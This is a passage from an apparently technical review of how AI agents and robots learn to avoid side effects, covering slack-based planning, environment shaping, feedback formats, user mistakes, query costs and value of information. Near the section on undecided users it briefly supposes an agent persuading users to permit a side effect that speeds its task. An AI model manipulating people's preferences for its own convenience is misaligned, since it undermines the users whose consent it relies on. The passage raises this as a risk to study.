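Once the agent has a penalty function, it has to decide how much extra time it may spend avoiding penalties. Saisubramanian and colleagues use *lexicographic* planning, which puts objectives in a strict order, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. The task comes first, so the agent computes the best value it could achieve on the task and considers only policies that come within a set distance (the *slack*) of it. From these, it picks the policy with the lowest expected penalty.

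Suppose the quickest route takes 10 minutes and leaves a stain on the rug, while a clean route takes 13. With no slack, the robot stains the rug, but with 3 minutes of slack it can take the clean route. If the user allows the task to take 15% longer, the slack is only 1.5 minutes, so the robot still stains the rug.

The agent can calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects:

1. Find the best value for the task with every action available.
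2. Remove all actions that have side effects.
3. Find the best value again.
4. Take the difference between the two values.

In the example, this gives 13 − 10 = 3. If no route remains after the second step, the side effects are unavoidable and the required slack is infinite. The user has to choose a limit in that case, or when the calculated slack is more than they will accept. In the test layouts where side effects were avoidable, the minimum was typically within 15% of the task's cost, so Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15% when side effects were unavoidable. When they gave the agent only part of the minimum slack, starting at 40%, it tended to cause more side effects, while the cost of the task itself hardly changed.

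The calculation assumes that the agent knows which actions have side effects. If the agent relies on lenient approvals, it finds only the slack needed to avoid severe side effects. If it relies on corrections, it may mark harmless actions as unacceptable and therefore ask the user for more slack than it needs.

The main alternative is to add the penalty to the cost of the task with some weight. Suppose there is also a route over the corner of the rug:

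| Route | Cost | Penalty | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Over the corner | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Around the rug | 13 | 0 | 13 |

A robot that adds time and penalty with equal weights goes around the rug, while a lexicographic robot with a slack of 1.5 goes over the corner. The weighted sum requires an exchange rate between dirt and time, and it doesn't limit the delay. Slack avoids both problems, so the user knows in advance how much performance they might lose. But the robot will use its slack even for a tiny reduction in the penalty. With a slack of 3, it would prefer a route that takes 13 units of time and has a penalty of 4.9 to one that takes 11 and has a penalty of 5. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest showing the user the results for several slack values, much like the first three columns of the table.

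They also compared their planner with a weighted-sum planner that used penalties learned from random queries. The weighted-sum planner did poorly no matter how many queries the agent had made, but with the true penalties it sometimes did almost as well as an agent that knew everything. This suggests that errors in the learned penalties are a bigger problem for the weighted-sum planner than for theirs, at least with the weight they chose.

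#### How the planner can waste its slack

A lexicographic planner may reject a clean route even when the slack is large enough. The planner that Saisubramanian and colleagues build on doesn't compare whole routes. It divides the slack among the steps and keeps an action a in state s only if

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) · δ

Q(s, a) is the task value the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does whatever is best for the task. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s, δ is the total slack, and γ is the discount factor. If the agent loses (1 − γ) · δ at every step, its total loss is (1 − γ) · δ · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ, so the total loss can never exceed the slack.

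However, in most detours, a single choice accounts for all the lost time. With a slack of 3 and a discount factor of 0.95, as in the tests, the agent may lose only 0.15 at any step. In the rug example, a single wasted move loses more than that, so the rule excludes the clean route even though its total loss is within the slack.

In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects*, Srivastava (2023) found that the lexicographic planner, given a slack of 5 on simple box-pushing layouts, still caused side effects because of how it distributed the slack. Srivastava's own planner, which limits only the total loss of task performance, caused none. It uses a linear program over occupancy measures, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' method, with one constraint on that loss and another on how often side effects happen. A builder who wants to promise users a certain slack should limit the total loss.

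### Side effects that depend on the whole route

A penalty for each action in each state can capture some combinations that separate permissions miss. For example, the agent can learn a high penalty for opening the outer door while the inner one is open, because its state includes both doors.

The method fails when the penalty depends on history that the state doesn't include. Suppose a passenger doesn't mind the car splashing through two puddles on a trip, but a third carries a penalty of 9. The car's state doesn't include the number of puddles so far. If the car spreads the penalty evenly, at 3 per puddle, it will take a detour with a penalty of 2 to avoid a single splash that the passenger wouldn't have minded.

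The designer could add a counter to the state, but every such addition makes planning harder. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) have the agent learn what it needs to remember, using a *finite state controller*, a small machine with a few memory nodes. Each event on the trip can move the controller from one node to another, and at the end it classifies the whole trip as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one.

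The user labels complete trips instead of single actions. In Srivastava's driving example, a trip has a mild side effect if the car drives fast through puddles for more than 25% of the trip's length. The agent never sees this rule, and uses expectation-maximisation to estimate how the controller should move between its memory nodes. This algorithm alternates between guessing which nodes the controller passed through and adjusting the probabilities to fit the guess. The planner then works with pairs of a state and a memory node, so a grid with 225 cells and a controller with three nodes would give 675 pairs. The designer still has to decide which events the controller can detect, such as high speed, a puddle or a nearby pedestrian.

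Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, also predict side effects from whole sequences, using supervised learning. Their method works in both discrete and continuous environments.

### Changing the environment instead of the agent

Environment shaping, such as rolling up a carpet, doesn't require the agent to learn anything, so it can help even when nobody knows whether the agent can represent the side effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues turn it into a search procedure. The agent shows the user some sample routes from its current plan. The procedure then scores each possible change to the environment:

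score = penalty before the change − penalty after it − cost of the change

The score is calculated as if the agent will keep to the same route. Suppose a route crosses three squares of a nine-square rug, with a penalty of 5 for each, or 15 in total. With the values used in the tests, removing the rug deducts 3.6 from the score and covering it with a protective sheet deducts 1.8. Removal scores 15 − 3.6 = 11.4 and the sheet scores 15 − 1.8 = 13.2, so the procedure tries the sheet first.

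The agent then plans again, since a change might affect its route. The procedure undoes the change if the agent can no longer finish its task within its slack, or if the side effects don't decrease. Otherwise it looks for more changes until the side effects are within the user's tolerance or no remaining change is worth making. Some changes, such as covering the rug with a sheet, can't affect the route because the agent's model doesn't include whether the rug is covered.

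In a box-pushing test with 24 possible changes, the simulated user needed to see at most five sample routes to find one that prevented all side effects. An agent that learned from approvals failed the same test, but it was at a disadvantage because it had no slack and lacked the features it needed to recognise the side effects. In a driving test with potholes, the procedure prevented all side effects after ten sample routes if it could try every change, but some remained when it could try only four.

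Users can't always make the change the procedure recommends. For example, most passengers don't have the skills and permission to fill a pothole. A permanent change can also interfere with the agent's other tasks or with other robots in the same place.

### Choosing the format as well as the question

Each format has weaknesses, so an agent might do better with a mixture. A user may be willing to correct a robot in detail near a fragile vase but prefer to give quick approvals elsewhere. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) presents *adaptive feedback selection*, a method for choosing where to ask for feedback and in what format.

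The method adds three formats to approvals, corrections and demonstrations. In two of them, the user also says whether a side effect is mild or severe when rejecting or correcting an action. In the third, *ranking*, the user picks the safer of two actions, and the agent records the other as unacceptable. Ranking can mislead the agent when both actions are harmless, because the user's choice is arbitrary but the agent still records a severe side effect for the action the user didn't pick.

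The agent also needs two numbers for each format: the probability that the user will answer, and the cost of answering in time or mental effort. An expert can supply them, or the agent can learn them from the user beforehand. It then repeats four steps:

1. Group the states into *clusters* with similar features, such as concrete, grass, and grass with puddles. The agent needs to do this only once.
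2. Pick *critical states* to ask about. The agent takes at least one state from each cluster, and more from clusters where its last predictions differed most from the user's answers.
3. Choose a format and ask about all these states in it.
4. Train the model on the answers and update the scores of the clusters and the format.

Clustering helps avoid the repetitive questions that random querying produces. If most of a city is concrete, an agent that picks places at random will mostly ask about concrete.

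#### Measuring what the agent got wrong

To compare predictions with answers in a state, the agent counts how many actions have no side effect, a mild one and a severe one. It turns the counts into shares, p̂ for the answers and q̂ for the predictions, and computes the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(p̂ ‖ q̂) = Σ p̂(l) · log(p̂(l) / q̂(l)), summed over the three labels l

In the paper's example, the agent predicted that all four actions were safe, but the user marked one as severe. The shares across the three categories are 0.75, 0 and 0.25 for the user's answers and 1, 0 and 0 for the agent's predictions. Because of this mismatch, the agent should ask more about similar states. The formula as written gives infinity here because it divides 0.25 by zero, so a builder has to replace the zeros with small positive numbers.

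Counting labels also ignores which action each label belongs to. Suppose the user says that going forward has a severe side effect and the other three moves are safe, but the agent predicts that going back is the severe one. Both sets of labels contain three safe actions and one severe action, so the divergence is zero. The agent would treat this state as learned and go forward over the rug. Comparing the labels action by action would avoid the problem.

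#### Scoring the formats

The agent chooses the format f with the highest score. The first part of the score combines information, cost and the chance of an answer, and has to be read as

score(f) = ψ(f) · V(f) / C(f) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the user answers in format f, V(f) is the information the agent gets from it, and C(f) is its cost. In the other terms, t is the current round number, n(f) is how often the user has answered in format f, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

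The published formula has V(f) in the denominator with the cost, so a format would score lower the more information it gave the agent. This contradicts the paper's description of the chosen format as the most informative one. It would also mean dividing by zero at the start, when V(f) is zero for every format. Suppose approval has an answer probability of 0.9, an information value V(f) of 0.1 and a cost of 1, while corrections have 0.6, 0.8 and 3. With V(f) in the numerator, the first part of the score is 0.09 for approval and 0.16 for corrections. With V(f) in the denominator, it is 9 for approval and 0.25 for corrections, so the agent would choose approval, which is easy to answer but gives it almost no information.

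Moving V(f) doesn't solve everything, because V(f) compares the user's answers with the predictions the agent makes *after* training on them. If the agent learns perfectly from a format, the two agree and V(f) is zero. When choosing critical states, the method uses the predictions the agent made before it got the answers, which shows where it was wrong. A builder should do the same when choosing formats.

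The square-root term gives a larger bonus to formats in which the agent has received few answers, so that it tries each one. But n(f) increases only when the user answers. If a user never gives demonstrations, n(f) stays at zero for that format and the bonus stays very large, so the agent will keep asking for demonstrations until its budget runs out. Counting requests instead of answers would fix this.

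#### Fewer side effects, but longer routes

The researchers first tested the method with simulated users on three tasks: crossing a city with grass and puddles, getting past vases, and pushing a box through hazard zones. It caused about as few side effects as the best of the other methods, or fewer. They conclude that it achieves this "without affecting the task performance substantially". The costs in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* don't support that:

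| Agent | City | Vases | Box-pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Uses an earlier method, reward inference | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Knows all the true penalties | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |
| Uses adaptive feedback selection | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |

In the city, the adaptive agent's costs are 79% higher than those of the agent that ignores side effects. They are 46% higher with the vases and 21% higher in box-pushing. Part of the increase comes from avoiding harm, since the agent that knows all the true penalties also takes longer routes. But in the city, the adaptive agent makes about 13 more moves than that agent. It may be overestimating the severity of mild side effects, because it records a rejected action as severe unless the user says otherwise.

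The agent adds penalties to the task's cost with equal weights, so nothing limits the delay. A slack of 15% would have kept the cost in the city below 42, but this would have ruled out even the perfectly informed agent's route, and the robot would have damaged more grass. Users should at least be able to choose, since which result is better depends on them.

#### The study with a robot arm

The researchers then had 30 people teach a real robot arm to carry a plush toy and a rigid box past other objects, some of them fragile. The participants first tried four formats and rated how much effort each took and how likely they were to answer in it. They then taught the robot under four methods, in varying order. The average penalties afterwards were:

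| Method | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Adaptive feedback selection | 3.83 |
| Reward inference | 5.00 |
| Demonstrations only, with chosen states | 10.50 |
| Adaptive formats, with random states | 11.55 |

Choosing the states and choosing the formats both helped a great deal. The adaptive method's advantage over reward inference, which also chooses formats by how much information they are expected to provide, is much less certain, because the difference is 1.17 and the standard error of the adaptive method's average is 1.21. Participants rated the robot as significantly more competent after adaptive selection than after demonstrations only or random states, but the difference between adaptive selection and reward inference was not significant.

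Participants rated workload on a seven-point scale. Approval scored 2.11 and demonstrations 2.62, the only significant difference between formats. Adaptive selection scored 2.34 overall and reward inference 2.64, which the researchers take as support for their prediction that adaptive selection reduces users' workload. However, the only significant difference between methods was between reward inference and the version of adaptive selection with random states, which scored 2.26. That version required the least work from users but left the robot with the highest penalty.

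## When the user's answer is wrong, missing or uninformed

Most of the methods so far assume that the user answers immediately and correctly. But a real user may be in a meeting, mix up two carpets, or not know what is in the box. Saisubramanian and colleagues count late and biased feedback among the main difficulties in learning about side effects from people.

A missing answer does little damage if the agent changes only what the user has permitted. The agent leaves alone any feature the user hasn't answered about, and only loses time. Silence is more dangerous when an agent learns from corrections, because it treats any action the user doesn't interrupt as acceptable, even if the user has left the room.

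Late answers can mislead both kinds of agent. If the user shouts "no" while the robot is on the rug, but the robot registers it only after moving to the doormat, it may protect the doormat instead of the rug. Permission given at noon to open the door may no longer hold in the evening, when the cat is home. An agent should therefore store each answer with the question and the situation it was about.

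### How mistaken permissions add up

A mistaken yes is more serious than a mistaken no, because the robot stops protecting the feature. Suppose that when a feature is locked, the user calls it free by mistake 2% of the time, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false permission in ten questions about locked features is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.

With 50 such questions it is 64%. Questions about free features add nothing to this risk.

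A false permission does harm only if the robot uses it, but a robot looking for a safe plan is likely to do so. Suppose there are ten routes, each blocked by one locked feature. The robot asks about them one by one and stops as soon as the user says yes. It should conclude that no safe plan exists, but 18% of the time it receives a false permission and acts on it.

How far the robot should trust a yes depends on how likely that answer was. In the earlier example with a new white carpet, there was a 5% chance that the user would allow the robot to cross it and a 90% chance that they would allow it to open the door. If users always say yes when a feature really is free, the chance that a yes about the carpet is a mistake is

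0.95 × 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05) = 28%.

For the door, it is only 0.2%. Zhang and colleagues' sequential method already uses such probabilities to choose questions, so a builder could also use them to decide which answers to check.

### Asking the same person again

Asking twice and requiring two yeses catches nearly all momentary slips, but not mistakes with a lasting cause, such as a user who has the wrong carpet in mind. If all mistakes were independent, the second question would reduce the error rate from 2% to 0.04% per feature, and the risk over ten locked features from 18% to 0.4%. If half of the 2% comes from lasting causes, the risk over ten features is still about 10%, and asking a third time hardly reduces it further.

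Psychologists have studied repeated answers under the name "the crowd within". *Measuring the crowd within again* describes the original experiment, in which Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people the same general knowledge questions twice. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* also found a benefit when people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, a decision closer to granting permission.

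Averaging a person's repeated answers doesn't help if the answers are all the same. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen. Averaging each person's estimates helped untrained participants. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people's estimates became much more accurate but varied so little that averaging no longer helped. Users are experts on their own homes, so they may well repeat the same answer, including any mistake in it.

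Fiechter and Kornell recommend that experts consult other people instead. A housemate can correct the user about what is in the box, but not about whether the user minds a dirty carpet.

Showing users their earlier answer and asking them to confirm it may be an even weaker check. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written responses. In 4 of 20 rounds, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why it was better. People failed to report 91% of these swaps. Many gave reasons that fitted the rejected response, although others gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

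People would probably notice more often if a robot misreported what they had said about their own cat, since these participants had no stake in the responses. But an agent that has misheard an answer shouldn't rely on the user to catch the error in a summary. It is safer to ask again in different words without showing the first answer. (Users may also approve requests out of habit, which is a particular problem for permission prompts.)

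### Allowing for mistakes when learning a reward

An agent that learns a reward function can build mistakes into its model of the user. Most such agents use the *noisy-choice model*, in which the chance of an answer rises exponentially with its value to the user:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the value of answer c, and the sum covers all the answers the user could give. The *rationality parameter* β, which measured the designer's skill in inverse reward design, sets how reliably the user picks the best answer. When β is 0, the user answers at random. When β is 1, the user picks the better of two routes 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3. When β is 5, the user picks the better route 99% of the time even if it is better by only 1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so β can only be interpreted relative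 to the scale of the rewards.

In the earlier example of the unseen surface, penalties of 0, 1 and 10 for crossing are equally likely, and the detour has a penalty of 3. Suppose the true penalty for crossing is 10, but the user is distracted and tells the robot to cross. If the robot assumes a β of 2, it gives the true penalty a probability of less than one in a million after this answer. It then needs four correct answers in a row before it takes the detour. If it assumes a β of 0.2, the true penalty still has a probability of 14%, and two correct answers are enough.

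Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that this asymmetry is general. If the user never makes mistakes, the true reward explains the answers at least as well as any other reward, whatever β the robot assumes. But if the user gives a wrong answer, the probability of that answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They conclude that a designer who can't estimate β well should guess low. A lower β makes the robot learn more slowly, though, and at zero it learns nothing.

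Underestimating a user's reliability (β) can also cause problems when the robot chooses what kind of feedback to ask for. In one simulation, users were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both formats underrated comparisons and often asked for the wrong kind of feedback. Even when β was the same for all formats, demonstrations were the most informative for reliable users, while comparisons were the most informative for unreliable ones.

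To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues told each user what to want, collected some feedback, and found the β that best explained it. With simulated users who followed the noisy-choice model, the fitted value worked about as well as the true one. Fitting β also helped with users who were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, though often much less than an exact model of the bias would have. It didn't help with users who were too optimistic about outcomes.

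They also tested seven people on a grid where the controls were deliberately slippery during demonstrations. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the robot could choose between the two formats. Seven people is a very small sample. The method also depends on people being able to act on a goal someone else has given them.

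The noisy-choice model assumes that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the stakes rise, so the robot is most confident in a yes when a mistaken yes would do the most harm. But someone who mishears a question may agree to anything, including a severe side effect. A builder can allow for this by assuming that the user answers at random some of the time. With an assumed rate of 4%, the robot with a β of 2 still gives the true penalty a probability of about 1% after the mistaken answer.

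Consistent errors do more damage than random ones. In another experiment, Wu trained reward models on comparisons with 30% of the answers reversed. The smaller model's ranking changed on 20% of test pairs when the reversed answers were chosen at random, and on 40% when they were the closest calls. Under the noisy-choice model, users would get up to half of the closest calls wrong, but not all of them. The usual accuracy check is also poor at detecting wrong answers, since reversing 10% of the answers at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

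### Asking for reasons and accepting "I don't know"

Basu and colleagues asked people which feature explained their preference between two drives, and modeled the answer as a noisy choice too. The chance that a user names a feature rises exponentially with the product of the weight they give it and how much the two drives differ in it. Someone who cares a lot about speed is therefore unlikely to name it if the car goes equally fast in both drives.

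In simulations with seven features, the robot learned faster from answers to comparisons and feature questions together than from comparisons alone, even when the users made mistakes. In a study with 10 people, each participant answered 20 questions of each type, and the robot learned one reward from each set. Participants then saw how the car would drive under each reward in ten new situations, and preferred the reward learned with feature questions 74% of the time.

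Feature questions can be hard, so Basu and colleagues let simulated users say "I don't know". A user gave this answer when all seven features were about equally likely to be the right one, with probabilities between roughly 8% and 21%. The robot then learned only from the comparison. After 40 questions, it gave the user's true weights a probability of 0.016, compared with 0.012 when users had to answer. These figures are averages over 100 runs with a single set of true weights.

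Basu and colleagues then told the robot which questions users would skip, so that it could avoid them. The probability of the true weights unexpectedly fell to 0.003. They suspected that the cause was *volume removal*, the robot's rule of choosing questions whose answers would rule out as many candidate rewards as possible.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) explains the flaw in volume removal. Suppose a robot shows the user the same drive twice and asks which is better. The user can only guess, so each answer has a probability of 1/2. Volume removal gives this question the highest possible score. It gives the same score to a question that half of users would certainly answer one way and half the other. Information gain, which subtracts the user's own uncertainty, gives the first question 0 bits and the second 1 bit.

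This suggests why modelling the skips did harm. Volume removal favours questions that users answer almost at random. If the robot doesn't model skipping, it asks many of these questions, but users skip them instead of guessing. Modelling the skips lets it choose questions that are just easy enough for users not to skip, and their answers are then little better than guesses. Basu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

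Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer, and in the simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. In separate tests with simulated users, an "About Equal" option also reduced the number of wrong answers.

If a user answers "I don't know" when asked for permission, the agent should treat the permission as unknown when it plans. It should not record the answer as a refusal, because the user may be able to answer after finding out more.

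### Users who have not made up their minds

Sometimes the user has no preference for the agent to discover. Someone who has never thought about floor finishes can't say whether the robot may use a cleaner that dulls oiled oak. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that agents should help such users form preferences. They borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of feature:

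- *Search features* need only a question, because the user already knows the answer. An example is whether the robot may open the door.
- *Experience features* need an example. The user might have to see a picture of the box in the hallway before deciding whether it is in the way.
- *Credence features* need an explanation, such as what the cleaner does to the wood.

The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were pretending to buy. For each feature, participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. People differed in which features they found hard, so an agent can't use a fixed list to decide which ones need explaining.

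Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark in which a language model helps simulated shoppers choose clothes, films or books, with 100 shoppers in each area. Each shopper has a target item but is at first aware of only a few of the preferences that distinguish it. After up to five turns of conversation, the model recommends five items and the shopper picks one, using only the preferences formed by then. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but shoppers chose the target only 27.6% of the time when they had to form their preferences in conversation with it. No model exceeded 56% in any area when preferences had to be formed this way.

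The five models asked many questions and showed examples, but the median number of explanations was zero for all of them. Their examples often left out features the shopper could have learned from. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. None of the five is among today's strongest models, so current agents may do better.

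The sweater study counted any written preference as a success and didn't check whether people still held it later. The simulated shoppers never change their minds, and one good example or explanation is always enough for them to recognize a preference. They also have a target from the start, so none of the preferences they discover can be wrong. So the benchmark can't detect when an agent persuades people to adopt a preference.

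This matters more for side effects than for sweaters, because an agent that could finish faster by scratching the floor benefits if the user permits it. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who had defended a choice they never made preferred it in later rounds. A careful agent would show the user the result with and without the side effect, and how long avoiding it would take. It should also be ready to ask again once the user has lived with the result.

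### Questions the user understands differently

Even a user who has a firm preference and answers carefully can give permission they didn't intend, because they understood the question differently from the agent. Suppose a robot's model represents a door only as open or closed. The robot asks, "May I open the door?" The user imagines it passing through and says yes, and the robot leaves the door open all night. Asking again wouldn't help, because the user would imagine the same thing.

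Saisubramanian and colleagues note that methods for querying users generally assume that people understand the agent's features. They describe finding such features, and checking that people understand them, as largely an open problem. Basu and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their feature questions don't work if the robot has learned features that nobody can put into words.

An agent can reduce the risk by asking about its planned actions rather than about a feature. For example, a robot could say, "I would open the back door now and leave it open until you come home." The user can then object to the part that counts as unimportant in the robot's model. Pictures or short simulated clips also work, as long as the simulation shows everything the user might care about.

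An answer such as "it depends" is also useful, because it usually means that the user distinguishes cases that the agent treats as one, such as an open door by day and by night. The agent should keep the feature locked until it can ask about each case separately. If its model doesn't include the time of day, it can't represent the difference, and the only safe choice is to treat the answer as a no.

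### People nobody asked

Even a perfect answer from the user covers only what the user minds. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the agent a separate reason to consider the people who come after it. When it finishes in state s′, it receives an extra reward of γ · α · F(s′), where γ is the discount factor and α, the *caring coefficient*, sets how much the others count. F measures how well other people can expect to do from s′. Since the agent may not know what they want, it works with several possible value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. The researchers compare three versions of F:

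- *Expected value:* Σ P(V) · V(s′)
- *Worst case:* the smallest V(s′) among those with a positive probability
- *No credit for improvements:* Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state

The versions can lead to different choices. Suppose a robot must decide where to leave a box that three housemates use equally often. The value of a location to each housemate is minus the number of steps they must walk to reach the box, and the robot's own effort is the same for every location.

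| Place | Housemates' values | Expected value | Worst case | No credit for improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | −1, −1, −8 | **−3.3** | −8 | −6.7 |
| Landing | −4, −4, −4 | −4 | **−4** | −5.3 |
| Where it was | −6, −6, −1 | −4.3 | −6 | **−4.3** |

The expected-value rule favours the majority, the worst-case rule favours whoever would be worst off, and the third rule leaves the box alone because moving it would hurt one housemate. None of the three forbids harm, so the robot would move the box under any of them if that saved enough time.

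In one of the researchers' kitchen simulations, an agent cooks with peanuts and the next cook has an allergy. An agent that considered only its own ability to cook there again wiped the kitchen down in one step, which left the next cook unable to use it. An agent that also considered the next cook's needs disinfected the kitchen, which took two steps.

Raising an agent's caring coefficient doesn't always improve the outcome. In another simulation, an agent with a coefficient of 0 walked through someone's garden, and one with a coefficient of 1 went around it. With a coefficient of 10, the agent used 50 steps to build a fence, which forced a third person to go around too. In a workshop simulation, raising the coefficient too far lowered the average reward of the agent and the next person.

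In these tests, the agent either knew exactly what the others wanted or chose between a few possibilities. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent with wrong beliefs about other people may fail to help them, or even harm them. The user can tell the agent who else uses the kitchen, and perhaps that one of them has an allergy, but is less reliable about how much a housemate minds an open fridge.

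The agent should ask the people affected when it can. If their answers conflict, it has to compare them. In the garden example, one trampled flower bed counts as much as 20 wasted steps only because the researchers chose both numbers. Real people's answers have no common scale, and someone who exaggerates would get more weight. Permissions avoid the need for a scale, but someone must still decide whether one housemate's refusal is enough to stop the robot. Asking the user who gave the order isn't a fair way to decide, because that user has an interest in the outcome.

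## What questions cost and when to stop asking

Asking twice, consulting housemates and explaining the options can all prevent mistakes, but they also give people more to do. To decide whether to ask another question, an agent needs a rough estimate of how much the question would burden people and how much the answer would improve its choice.

### What people pay for a question

Most obviously, questions take up the user's time. In the tests on box-pushing and driving, the agent could make up to 7,000 queries. At five seconds each, a real user would need almost ten hours to answer them all.

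An interruption is itself a burden, because the user has to get back to whatever they were doing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which studies when agents should ask for clarification during long tasks, cites two older studies of interruptions. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed that how well a task turns out depends on when the interruption comes, and Mark and colleagues (2008) measured how burdensome it is for people to recover from a badly timed one.

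The user's mental effort varies with the format, since demonstrating a task is harder than approving a single move. Asking also delays the task, as when a robot waits two hours for an answer that takes five seconds to give. Finally, the agent needs computing time to choose the question.

Reducing one burden on the user can increase another. In the earlier example with a door and two boxes, the robot needed 1.7 questions on average if it asked them one at a time. Suppose each question is a separate interruption, and that each interruption has a burden of i and each answer a burden of a. The expected total is 1.7 × (i + a), while asking about all three features in one message has a total of i + 3a. The single message is less burdensome if an interruption is more than about 1.9 times as burdensome as an answer, even though some of the answers may turn out to be unnecessary.

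Most methods ignore differences in how much each question burdens the user. Zhang and colleagues either limit the number of features in a question or minimise the expected number of questions, so every question counts the same. Adaptive feedback selection sets a separate burden for each feedback format. Other methods subtract a penalty, sometimes called a *bother cost*, from the agent's reward whenever it asks a question.

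*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) uses a more detailed charge for language-model agents. It counts the questions and adds two surcharges, one for questions that are hard to read and one for questions the agent could have avoided. A language model does the scoring. If it gives a question a value of v, based on how useful the answer should be when the agent asks, the surcharge for avoidability is 1 − v/10. A question with a value of 10 has no such surcharge, and one with a value of 4 has a surcharge of 0.6. The agent's utility is

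U = R − λ · A

where R is the task reward, A is the total attention cost, and λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of that cost. The researchers checked the language model's scores against people's judgements. This helps with A, but λ depends on who the user is and what they are doing at the time.

Few papers measure how much questions burden the people who answer them. The 30 participants who taught the robot arm rated the effort each format took, and Rahtz and colleagues reported the hours their contractors spent. More often, researchers set the burden themselves. *LHAW* (2026) does this by describing the user in the agent's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 64.9% of the checkpoints in a set of underspecified tasks when the user was described as a supervisor. When the user was a busy executive, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, it reached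 56%, but each question produced about 1.4 times as much gain. The model asked more selectively, but its instructions didn't specify how many failed tasks were acceptable to save the executive's time.

### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the agent's decision from hearing an answer, before subtracting the cost of asking:

VoI = E[max over π of V(π | answer)] − max over π of V(π)

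V(π) is the expected value of policy π given what the agent believes now, and V(π | answer) is its expected value after the agent hears the answer. E averages over the possible answers. The agent should ask if the result is larger than the cost of the question.

In the unseen surface example, the penalty for crossing is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 10. If the robot doesn't ask, it takes the detour, which has a penalty of 3.

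| True penalty for crossing | Robot pays without asking | Robot pays with a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 (detour) | 0 (crosses) |
| 1 | 3 (detour) | 1 (crosses) |
| 10 | 3 (detour) | 3 (detour) |
| Average | 3 | 1.33 |

The answer is therefore worth 1.67 on one trip. If the question costs 2, the robot shouldn't ask for a single trip, but it should if it expects to make two or more. Over a hundred trips the answer is worth about 167 if it stays true. If there is a 2% chance after each trip that the user replaces the floor, the robot can expect to use the answer on only 43 of the hundred trips, and the answer's value falls to about 72.

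Asking "Would you rather I crossed it than took the detour?" is worth 1.67 to the robot, as much as learning the exact penalty. Asking "Do you mind at all if I cross it?" is worth only 1. If the user answers the first question wrongly 10% of the time, its value falls to 1.27 per trip.

All these numbers need a common unit. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that balancing a task against its side effects is difficult when the two have different units, and the burden of a question may add a third. An agent's builder could express everything in minutes of delay by asking users how long a detour they would accept to avoid a question.

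In the example, the robot never learns the penalty unless it asks. But users can object to many side effects afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user minds a box in the hallway. If having to put it back counts as a loss of 3, acting first has an expected loss of 0.6, so the robot should not ask a question that counts as a loss of 1. If there is the same 20% chance that the move ruins something worth 50, the expected loss is 10, and the robot should ask. REVOIR completed more tasks, matched users' preferences better and asked fewer questions than several alternatives, including choosing questions by information gain.

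In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of rule with confidence thresholds, under which an agent asks whenever it is not sure enough. A fixed threshold doesn't vary with the stakes, so the agent needs the same confidence to book a flight as to diagnose an illness. In four areas, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, the value-of-information rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative. Its largest advantage was 1.36 utility points, in settings where each question carried a high penalty. The rule needs no tuned threshold, but someone still has to set the penalty for asking.

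### Questions that only pay off together

In the one-box house, permission to move the box was useless without permission to open the door. When every permission is useless without another, an agent that values each question separately never asks any. Suppose the detour takes ten moves, and the only other route takes six but requires permission to open a door and to move a box. The user is 50% likely to allow opening the door and 60% likely to allow moving the box.

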